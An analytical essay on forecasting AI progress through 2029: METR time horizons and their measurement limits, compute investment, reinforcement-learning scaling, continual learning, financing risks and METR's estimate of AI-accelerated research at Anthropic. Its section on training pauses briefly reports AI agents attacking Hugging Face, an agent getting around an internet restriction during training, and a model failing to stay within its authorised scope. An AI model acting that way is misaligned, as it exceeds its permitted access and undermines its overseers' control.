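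Results from later models do not settle the question either. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 with a 4.3-month doubling time gives time horizons of about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's estimates were higher, but both predictions fall within its intervals. The results are compatible with steady exponential growth, faster growth, or an S-curve with a high enough ceiling.

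Researchers disagree more about the horizons themselves, especially at an 80% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. The Bayesian model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length but only about 5 for a randomly chosen task, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the success rate. A statistician who works with METR said that his own Bayesian model, also based on randomly chosen tasks, gave horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the difference came from tasks no person had completed, whose lengths METR had to estimate. On the linear path, using the Bayesian model's estimate for a randomly chosen task instead of an average one delays a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

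Growth rates can be measured more reliably than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

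ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones, and the chart would understate how fast models have improved.

### How much a curve must bend before it shows

A little algebra shows why nobody can find a distant ceiling in data like these. Suppose the horizon itself, in hours, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of K. Long before the inflection point, this curve almost coincides with the exponential K × exp(r(t − t0)). Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives:

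y(t) / (K × exp(r(t − t0))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t − t0))) = 1 − y(t)/K

At every date, the logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point. If the horizon starts out doubling every four months, the slowdown unfolds like this:

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Date | Doubling time at that date |
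|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.7 months before the inflection point | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 20% | 8 months before | 5 months |
| 33% | 33% | 4 months before | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | at the inflection point | 8 months |
| 67% | 67% | 4 months after | 12 months |
| 80% | 80% | 8 months after | 20 months |

The horizon takes ln 9 / r, or about 13 months, to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it. This is log2 9, or about 3.17, times the initial doubling time. The horizon grows fivefold over those months, while an exponential with the same initial doubling time grows ninefold.

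METR says its 95% intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. The curve falls that far below the old exponential trend, a 50% shortfall, only at about the inflection point, so a single model's result would not look out of line until then. Several results together can reveal a smaller shortfall, but not as well as their number suggests, because every model is tested on the same tasks and an unrepresentative set affects all the results. Forecasters also have to estimate the matching exponential from the same results, so once the curve starts to bend, their estimate falls too. At a fifth of the ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened only from 4 months to 5. The Bayesian reanalysis could not have ruled out that change, since its 95% interval for the doubling time was 3.7 to 5.1 months.

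If the ceiling were 120 hours, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached a tenth of it in February 2026, and the inflection point would come in about March 2027. For most of the year in between, the chart would look much the same as it would with no ceiling.

A trend can also bend because of the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard the tasks are for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time they take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain.

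Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 (March 2023), with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), with a horizon of about an hour. The horizon grew faster after that, though it should have grown more slowly if ability had risen steadily throughout. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and if anything, their finding makes the recent acceleration on METR's tasks look more impressive.

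### When the test runs out

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that could challenge the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even version 1.1 of the task suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR called its result for Mythos Preview "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Nguyen and Fithian note that METR stopped adding models to the original chart after that result, in May 2026.

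A test near its limit can make progress appear to accelerate, just as a saturated exam can make it appear to stop. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours and raises the possibility that the apparent acceleration is an artefact. METR found that its estimate for this model depended heavily on a few tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimated horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of open-ended research-engineering tasks on which the model did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

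A stranger problem is that failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates, and a few failures on trivial tasks make that curve slope more gently, which predicts more successes on very long tasks. If the test had included plenty of 50-hour tasks, the model's actual results on them would have corrected the prediction.

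The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. Skilled people never completed some of them, so a researcher estimated how long those tasks would take, sometimes with an expert's help. Where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, four-fifths of the estimates were within a factor of four. Among the tasks that appear longest, more will have been overestimated than underestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be in that group. METR's rough correction would lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The correction barely affects earlier models, so part of the steep rise at the end of the chart may come from overestimated task lengths.

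Using a stricter success rate would keep the existing tasks useful for longer, which would help anyone looking for a plateau. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that Mythos had "broken" the chart only at a 50% success rate, leaving plenty of room at 80% or 95%. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour, far shorter than the longest tasks. But the 80% horizon has its own errors. METR found that reasonable changes to its method could double the figure, and that noise in the task lengths lowers it for all models. Marcus adds that Mythos was not far off the trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of work. A new model may therefore look like a leap on one measure and ordinary progress on another.

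METR's record has gaps even in the range it can measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR lacks the capacity to test every release and sometimes takes a while to publish a result. If METR skips two models and then measures a third, the chart will show a flat stretch followed by a jump, even though progress may have been steady.

### Longer and less checkable tasks

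On 20 November 2026 METR published a new set of evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the second half of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original test. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, with no sign of an inflection point even on the longer tasks.

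Models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

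These results show that models are weaker at such work than at coding, but not whether they are improving more slowly. METR would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks to find that out. The count of useful evaluations could also stay at zero for years while models improved, and something similar may have happened with the GPT models on ARC-AGI-1. The judges could detect progress sooner if they graded each design on a scale from hopeless to publishable, but every grade would take up an expert's time, whereas a program did all the marking in METR's original test.

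## Why expect large gains in the next two or three years?

Past progress can't show how much of the current rise is left, so people who expect large gains soon base their forecasts on what is already under way. Companies have ordered chips, current methods still improve with more computing power, laboratories have unreleased results, and researchers are working on successors to current methods. Some of these facts are strong evidence about 2027 but weak evidence about 2029.

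### Computing power on order

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres and chips, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Companies have told investors to expect more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. That would be another record, about 37% above 2026, but growth would be slower.

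Much of the money is hard to take back. At the end of September, Google had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. Construction times also limit which data centers can open soon. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that some of the largest went from empty land to operation in under two years. Nearly every large site that will open in 2027 is therefore already under construction. A site begun in November 2026 would open between about the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030.

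Epoch AI tracks the computing power of the world's largest AI data center over time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The record stood at 80,000 in August 2024, and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was due to reach 1.1 million in July 2026. The record has doubled about every seven months. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That would be a 3.4-fold increase in 18 months, whereas doubling every seven months would give an almost sixfold increase. Either growth in the largest sites is slowing, or someone is building a bigger one that is missing from Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

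80,000 Hours estimates that companies are on track to at least triple the computing power available for training each year until 2028. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total supply grows at the same rate, training compute can triple each year only if leading developers get a larger share of the chips or use more of their share for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Starting from 25%, they would need about 36% after two years. That looks achievable, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the world's supply only doubled each year, they would need 56%.

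Tripling would also be slower than recent growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Growth would then fall from fivefold to 3.6-fold a year, so it could slow somewhat further and still match the estimate from 80,000 Hours.

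Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, was less optimistic. It predicted that growth would soon slow because investors facing uncertain returns would want to see how one generation of products sold before paying for the next, and because larger projects would take longer to build. A year later, Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in new capacity was still slowing, but the evidence was not statistically significant and might only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The paper may have been right that growth would slow, but predicted it too early.

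Tripling twice gives nine times as much computing power. If companies used all of it for pretraining, the scaling law described earlier implies that the gap between the loss and its floor would shrink by about 28%. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, as 80,000 Hours estimates they have, the gap would shrink by 48%. These figures don't show how much the models' abilities would improve.

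Some of the new chips will also be used to serve customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying users of Anthropic's models running into usage limits and outages because the company was short of servers. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. When demand exceeds their expectations, they must choose between serving current customers and training the next model.

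### How much room reasoning training has left

Łukasz Kaiser co-invented the transformer and led research behind OpenAI's o1. In a December 2025 interview with Jon Hernandez, quoted in TeamDay's *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025), he said that reasoning was such a new paradigm that it was still "on this very steep path up". He said OpenAI had scaled it up only a little and there were many more research ideas to try. He expected there might be "a very sharp improvement in the next year or two". He saw chips and energy as the ultimate bottleneck.

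Kaiser had seen experiments that outsiders had not, but he also worked for a company that needed investors' money to keep buying chips. AI improved sharply the following year, as he expected. Reasoning may not account for all of that improvement, because OpenAI's base models also improved steeply in 2026, and Kaiser had contrasted rapid progress in reasoning with diminishing returns from scaling up transformers.

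Toby Ord, the philosopher who doubted OpenAI's loss chart, reached a gloomier view of the same method in two essays from autumn 2025. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he compared how much information a model can learn from in each kind of training. If an attempt at a problem earns only a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average this many bits of information:

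H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt passed gives the model at most 1 bit of information, when it succeeds half the time, and only about 0.011 bits when it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. In pretraining, every token provides feedback. OpenAI's best recent base model had a loss of 0.76 on the company's own code, which is about 1.1 bits per token if the loss uses natural logarithms. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of code would provide about 11,000 bits, while a model that writes 10,000 tokens before learning whether it passed receives at most one. Ord estimated that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000, with the largest drops on the longest tasks.

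But some bits are more valuable than others. Many of the bits in a web page concern names and turns of phrase, while the single bit at the end of a proof concerns the skill that developers want to improve. This is probably why reasoning training worked so well despite its poor ratio of bits to computing. Ord's argument is strongest for long agent tasks, where each bit takes hours of computing.

Ord's second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, used the charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME problems from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, a ninefold increase would add about 16 points on a similar exam, a real but modest gain for two years of record spending. Ord also estimated that companies had already increased reinforcement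 learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, which they can't do again.

Ord's slope comes from one model and one exam, and better training recipes can change it. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied this directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments. They found that the score, R, rises with the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, C, along an S-curve:

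R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the amount of computing power that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Plotted against the logarithm of computing power, C, the score again follows a logistic function. If B is 1, a company that has used Cmid has half the possible gain, and nine times as much computing power would take it to 90%. The same ninefold increase would take a company already at 90% to about 99%. Kaiser and Ord's disagreement is partly about which of these companies OpenAI resembles.

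Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a 100,000-chip-hour run from its earlier part, so a laboratory can sometimes tell how much more a particular run will improve. Some changes to the training recipe only reduced the compute needed, but others raised the performance ceiling, as did using a larger base model. The prediction applies to one recipe, one model and problems like those in training, so it can't be used to forecast the ceiling for the next base model.

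A more basic doubt is whether reasoning training creates new abilities. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* cites signs that current methods may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. The best-known evidence is an April 2025 experiment by Yang Yue and colleagues. Models with reasoning training did better than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up or moved ahead, because they solved some problems that the trained models never did. A month later, researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite. After longer training on more varied problems, their model solved some tasks that its base model failed on every attempt.

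This dispute matters less for the next two years than for the years after. A model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it nine times in ten has become useful, even if it had the ability all along. But if the sceptics are right, reasoning training will run out of problems that models can already solve occasionally, unless pretraining keeps adding more.

### What laboratories know first

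People inside AI companies see models before the public does. The length of this lead varies, and only some of the dates are public:

| Model | Earliest public evidence that it, or a forerunner, existed | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Announced February 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months |
| GPT-4 | Finished training August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o1 | Press reports of a forerunner called Q*, November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months |
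| o3 | Announced December 2024 | April 2025 | 4 months |

The average lead is 7.5 months. The true lead was longer in some cases, since OpenAI's staff knew about o3 before the company announced it. For finished or nearly finished models, a reasonable estimate is six months to a year. OpenAI was also ahead of its products in September 2026, when it claimed that its best internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems.

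Insiders can foresee new methods further ahead than they can foresee new models. OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning, in May 2023, 16 months before it released o1. Someone working on that project could have guessed that training models to reason would soon matter. But the same person would have known of other promising projects that failed, and those rarely appear in histories of the field.

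Inside knowledge covers roughly the first year of a two- or three-year forecast, and perhaps a little more for someone who judges early research well. Beyond that, insiders extrapolate like everyone else, though with better data.

A longer delay before releasing a model doesn't necessarily help an AI company's staff predict progress beyond it. If the company holds back a finished model for a year, its staff can predict the next public release with great confidence, but they know no more than before about the model after that.

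### Methods in development

According to 80,000 Hours, researchers are trying to fix two weaknesses in models, which need huge numbers of examples and don't keep learning after training. A company normally freezes a model's parameters before releasing it. The model can use the information it is given during a conversation, but that information isn't available in the next conversation unless something saves notes for it. This could make a year-long project difficult for a model, as it would be for an employee who forgot each day's work overnight.

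The obvious remedy is to keep training the model, but neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training and by 71% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added parameters. With their own method, the score fell by 11% and the model learned just as many new facts. Their method uses a special memory layer and changes only the slots that the new facts use much more than other text does.

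In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (June 2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. The model scored 47% on questions about the passages without access to the text, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. It still forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones, and testing each set of notes took half a minute or more, which is very slow for reinforcement learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses a model as its own teacher. One copy is given a worked example, and a second copy is trained to give similar answers without it. A single model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

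Work on learning from fewer examples has also produced striking results, though on narrower tasks. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung reported a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, beating many language models thousands of times its size. It learned from about a thousand puzzles and altered copies of them, and it revised its answers repeatedly. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, so the method is not yet general-purpose in the sense used here.

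These prototypes are small, far smaller than even GPT-3. The MIT model had 7 billion parameters, and the largest version of Hope, a continual-learning design that Google presented in November 2025, had 1.3 billion. To be proven at scale, a method would have to work on a leading model, improve with more computing power and keep working through months of use by people who teach it contradictory or malicious things. No published result comes close to meeting all three conditions, though laboratories may have unpublished results that do.

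Earlier methods took years to get from prototype to scale. Google published the transformer in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human ratings in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained networks to check solutions to school mathematics problems in 2021, three years before o1. At that pace, prototypes from 2025 would reach scale between 2028 and 2030, though these three examples are all methods that succeeded. Companies have far more money and computing power now, which could shorten the interval. Even so, a forecast for 2027 shouldn't rely on continual learning, though one for 2029 might have to.

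Large gains in the next two or three years may not require continual learning. 80,000 Hours mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI will not be able to learn most jobs without it, but adds that more pretraining and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) might be enough. Developers can use existing methods to build a model that rereads a year of notes every morning, although this is an expensive substitute for remembering them.

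### Work that is hard to check

The forecast could still prove wrong before 2029 for several reasons. 80,000 Hours considers the strongest case against rapid progress to be that AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, vague ones, where success is hard to check.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives unusually detailed evidence of this difference (SWE stands for software engineering). Redwood estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. On two projects that might take a person between 3 and 30 years, the models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, they made between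 a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they chose poor ideas and wasted time on small adjustments.

This is because easily checked tasks have two advantages. Developers can reward success during training, and the model can test its own work and fix whatever fails, so an error in judgement rarely ruins the project. Redwood Research thinks the second advantage is larger. It finds that taste and judgement are improving much more slowly, perhaps because they depend mostly on pretraining. These findings come from one researcher's trials, and others can't repeat them because the post doesn't disclose what the software projects were.

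Slow progress on one part of a job limits the benefit of fast progress on the rest. If coding takes a share s of an engineer's time and AI makes it k times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k). If coding takes half the engineer's time and AI makes it 10 times as fast, output rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double. Large gains in measured capability could therefore be real even if most offices change much less.

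Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at vaguer work too. 80,000 Hours says METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. It also quotes Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026, Griffin said that AI's work looked insightful for the first few sentences and was garbage after that. In May, he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced degrees in finance would do in weeks or months. This is anecdotal, but Griffin had no obvious reason to exaggerate what AI can do.

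### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a break in the trend. By autumn 2026, all of these were at least causing concern.

Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because shortages had made suppliers late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading ones. That share can at most double, so growth from giving AI chips more of TSMC's capacity will run out, probably towards the end of the period, though a war over Taiwan could end it at any time.

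The difficulty of supplying power depends as much on where data centers are built as on how much power they need. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, while the United States and China could supply it more easily. Better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten, so computing per watt has grown by roughly 40% a year.

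On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%, and the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, dropped to at least 10% below its recent peak. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) linked the losses to midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also traced them to companies involved in building data centres. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in value and that investors worried about debt, interest rates and construction delays. Trading in index futures the next morning pointed to a partial recovery.

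A one-day fall in share prices doesn't cancel contracts, but this one came when the largest companies were starting to need outside funding. Over the past year their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 70% to about $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says that the companies can no longer pay for the expansion from their own earnings, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. Alphabet's shares had just fallen 13% in a day, and after a fall of that size a company must issue about 15% more shares to raise the same sum.

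Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Its test case was Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building plan when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders then provided nearly $50 billion of debt, largely because Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion for the chips and will pay out about $24 billion of it by the summer of 2027, in stages, as the equipment arrives. Most of the debt that Broadcom guarantees pays 5.75% interest, while the debt it doesn't guarantee pays 8.5%. The Information has taken the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Its article covered a panel of executives whose companies rent out AI chips and need a lot of capital themselves.

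Epoch AI's case is good evidence about chips already financed, but weaker evidence about what lenders will do after a market fall. We can estimate how much it would matter if lenders pulled back. Suppose the world's AI computing power is 1 today and has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that buyers added 60% of it in the past year. Suppose also that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before, and that nobody retires old chips.

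| Yearly spending on chips | Computing power after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps capacity growing 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Stays at its present level | 1.9 | 3.25 |
| Falls by half and stays there | 1.45 | 2.13 |

Even if spending halved immediately, computing power would still double in two years. Progress would probably slow, because most companies could no longer triple the computing power used for training every year, but they would still have more than they have today. Companies that depend on outside money, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would suffer more than Google or Microsoft.

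### Pauses and withheld models

Companies can also choose to pause training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity tests. In late September, after an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards.

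Pauses this short barely affect a two-year forecast. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If everything stopped for two weeks, it would grow 59-fold, and if everything stopped for six months, 23-fold. A pause at one company would slow growth less, because its rivals continue, its chips keep arriving and its researchers can prepare for the restart. Only a long pause across several leading companies would make a forecast of large gains wrong, and 80,000 Hours excludes that case from its forecast.

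Release is much easier to interrupt than research. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Someone forecasting from chips and methods could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would train a successor to GPT-6 Astra by the autumn, but would have been wrong to predict that the public would be using it in October.

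## Does AI's help with AI research shorten the gaps between methods?

By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of building their successors. They can improve a method already in use, for example by writing faster training code or running hundreds of experiments on reinforcement-learning settings. They can help turn a prototype into a method that works at scale. They can also help researchers find new methods, which affects the long-run pace most.

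Suppose researchers discover a promising prototype every two years, in 2025, 2027 and 2029, and each takes three years to develop. New methods arrive in 2028, 2030 and 2032. If AI halves the development time, they arrive in mid-2026, mid-2028 and mid-2030. Every method arrives 18 months earlier, but the gaps between them are still two years. The gaps shrink only if prototypes also appear more often. If AI only improves existing methods, the new ones still arrive in 2028, 2030 and 2032.

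### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

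In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

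The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast. Anthropic has probably sped up, but the evidence that its pace has doubled is much weaker.

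METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic was still adding compute, but compute growing at its old rate can only explain progress continuing at the old rate. METR could check whether compute growth had changed because it had access to the company's figures for many kinds of training. Outsiders have to rely on METR's account.

How much of the acceleration is due to AI is much less certain. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's guess of perhaps 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. A new training method on the steep part of its curve, or a pretraining improvement like the one OpenAI reported in 2026, would also make benchmark scores rise faster, even if people had done all the research.

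Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

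Another way to estimate how much AI helps researchers is to count code instead of asking people. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. As a rough check, if code accounts for a third of what goes into research and output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. But some of the new code may be less valuable, because people would not have bothered to write it when coding took more effort. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

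Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant to human researchers. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, although it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. An assistant could still bring a new method closer by making it easier for a researcher to test a hunch. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that has happened there. In a statement in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. The redactions therefore remove the information needed to tell whether Anthropic is climbing its present S-curves faster or has started new ones.

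### Anthropic's own answer

Anthropic had given a lower figure in its August Risk Report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two plausible. In September, according to thezvi, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

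METR's estimate of 1.9 covers the whole increase in the pace of benchmark gains, whatever caused it, while Anthropic's figure covers only the speed-up that came from AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.72 times as fast, which is still "not yet a factor of 2". At that share, the total would have to be 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, and METR's interval includes 2.25.

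The comparison is harder because the baselines may differ. METR compared Anthropic with itself in an earlier period, when its engineers were already using Claude. Anthropic's wording suggests a comparison with doing the same research without AI. The earlier speedup was not measured, but even a modest one could raise the total from below two to above it. If AI had already made research 1.2 times as fast during METR's baseline period, a further factor of 1.72 would bring the total to 2.06.

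The dates also differ, since METR's data ran into October and included models that finished training after the August report. But METR did not attribute the whole disagreement to timing. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and said that the public report "overall understates" what was happening at the time. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Because the central estimate was so close to two and so uncertain, "about two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

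### When a feedback loop sustains itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating by itself. Whether it does depends on how quickly research becomes harder.

Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in 12 months, so that it needs half as much computing power for the same result. The easiest ideas are now used up, and the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. But the better algorithms also produce better AI, which makes research faster by some factor, s. The next doubling therefore takes 1.5/s times as long as the last one. With a fixed number of researchers and chips, the doublings take this many months:

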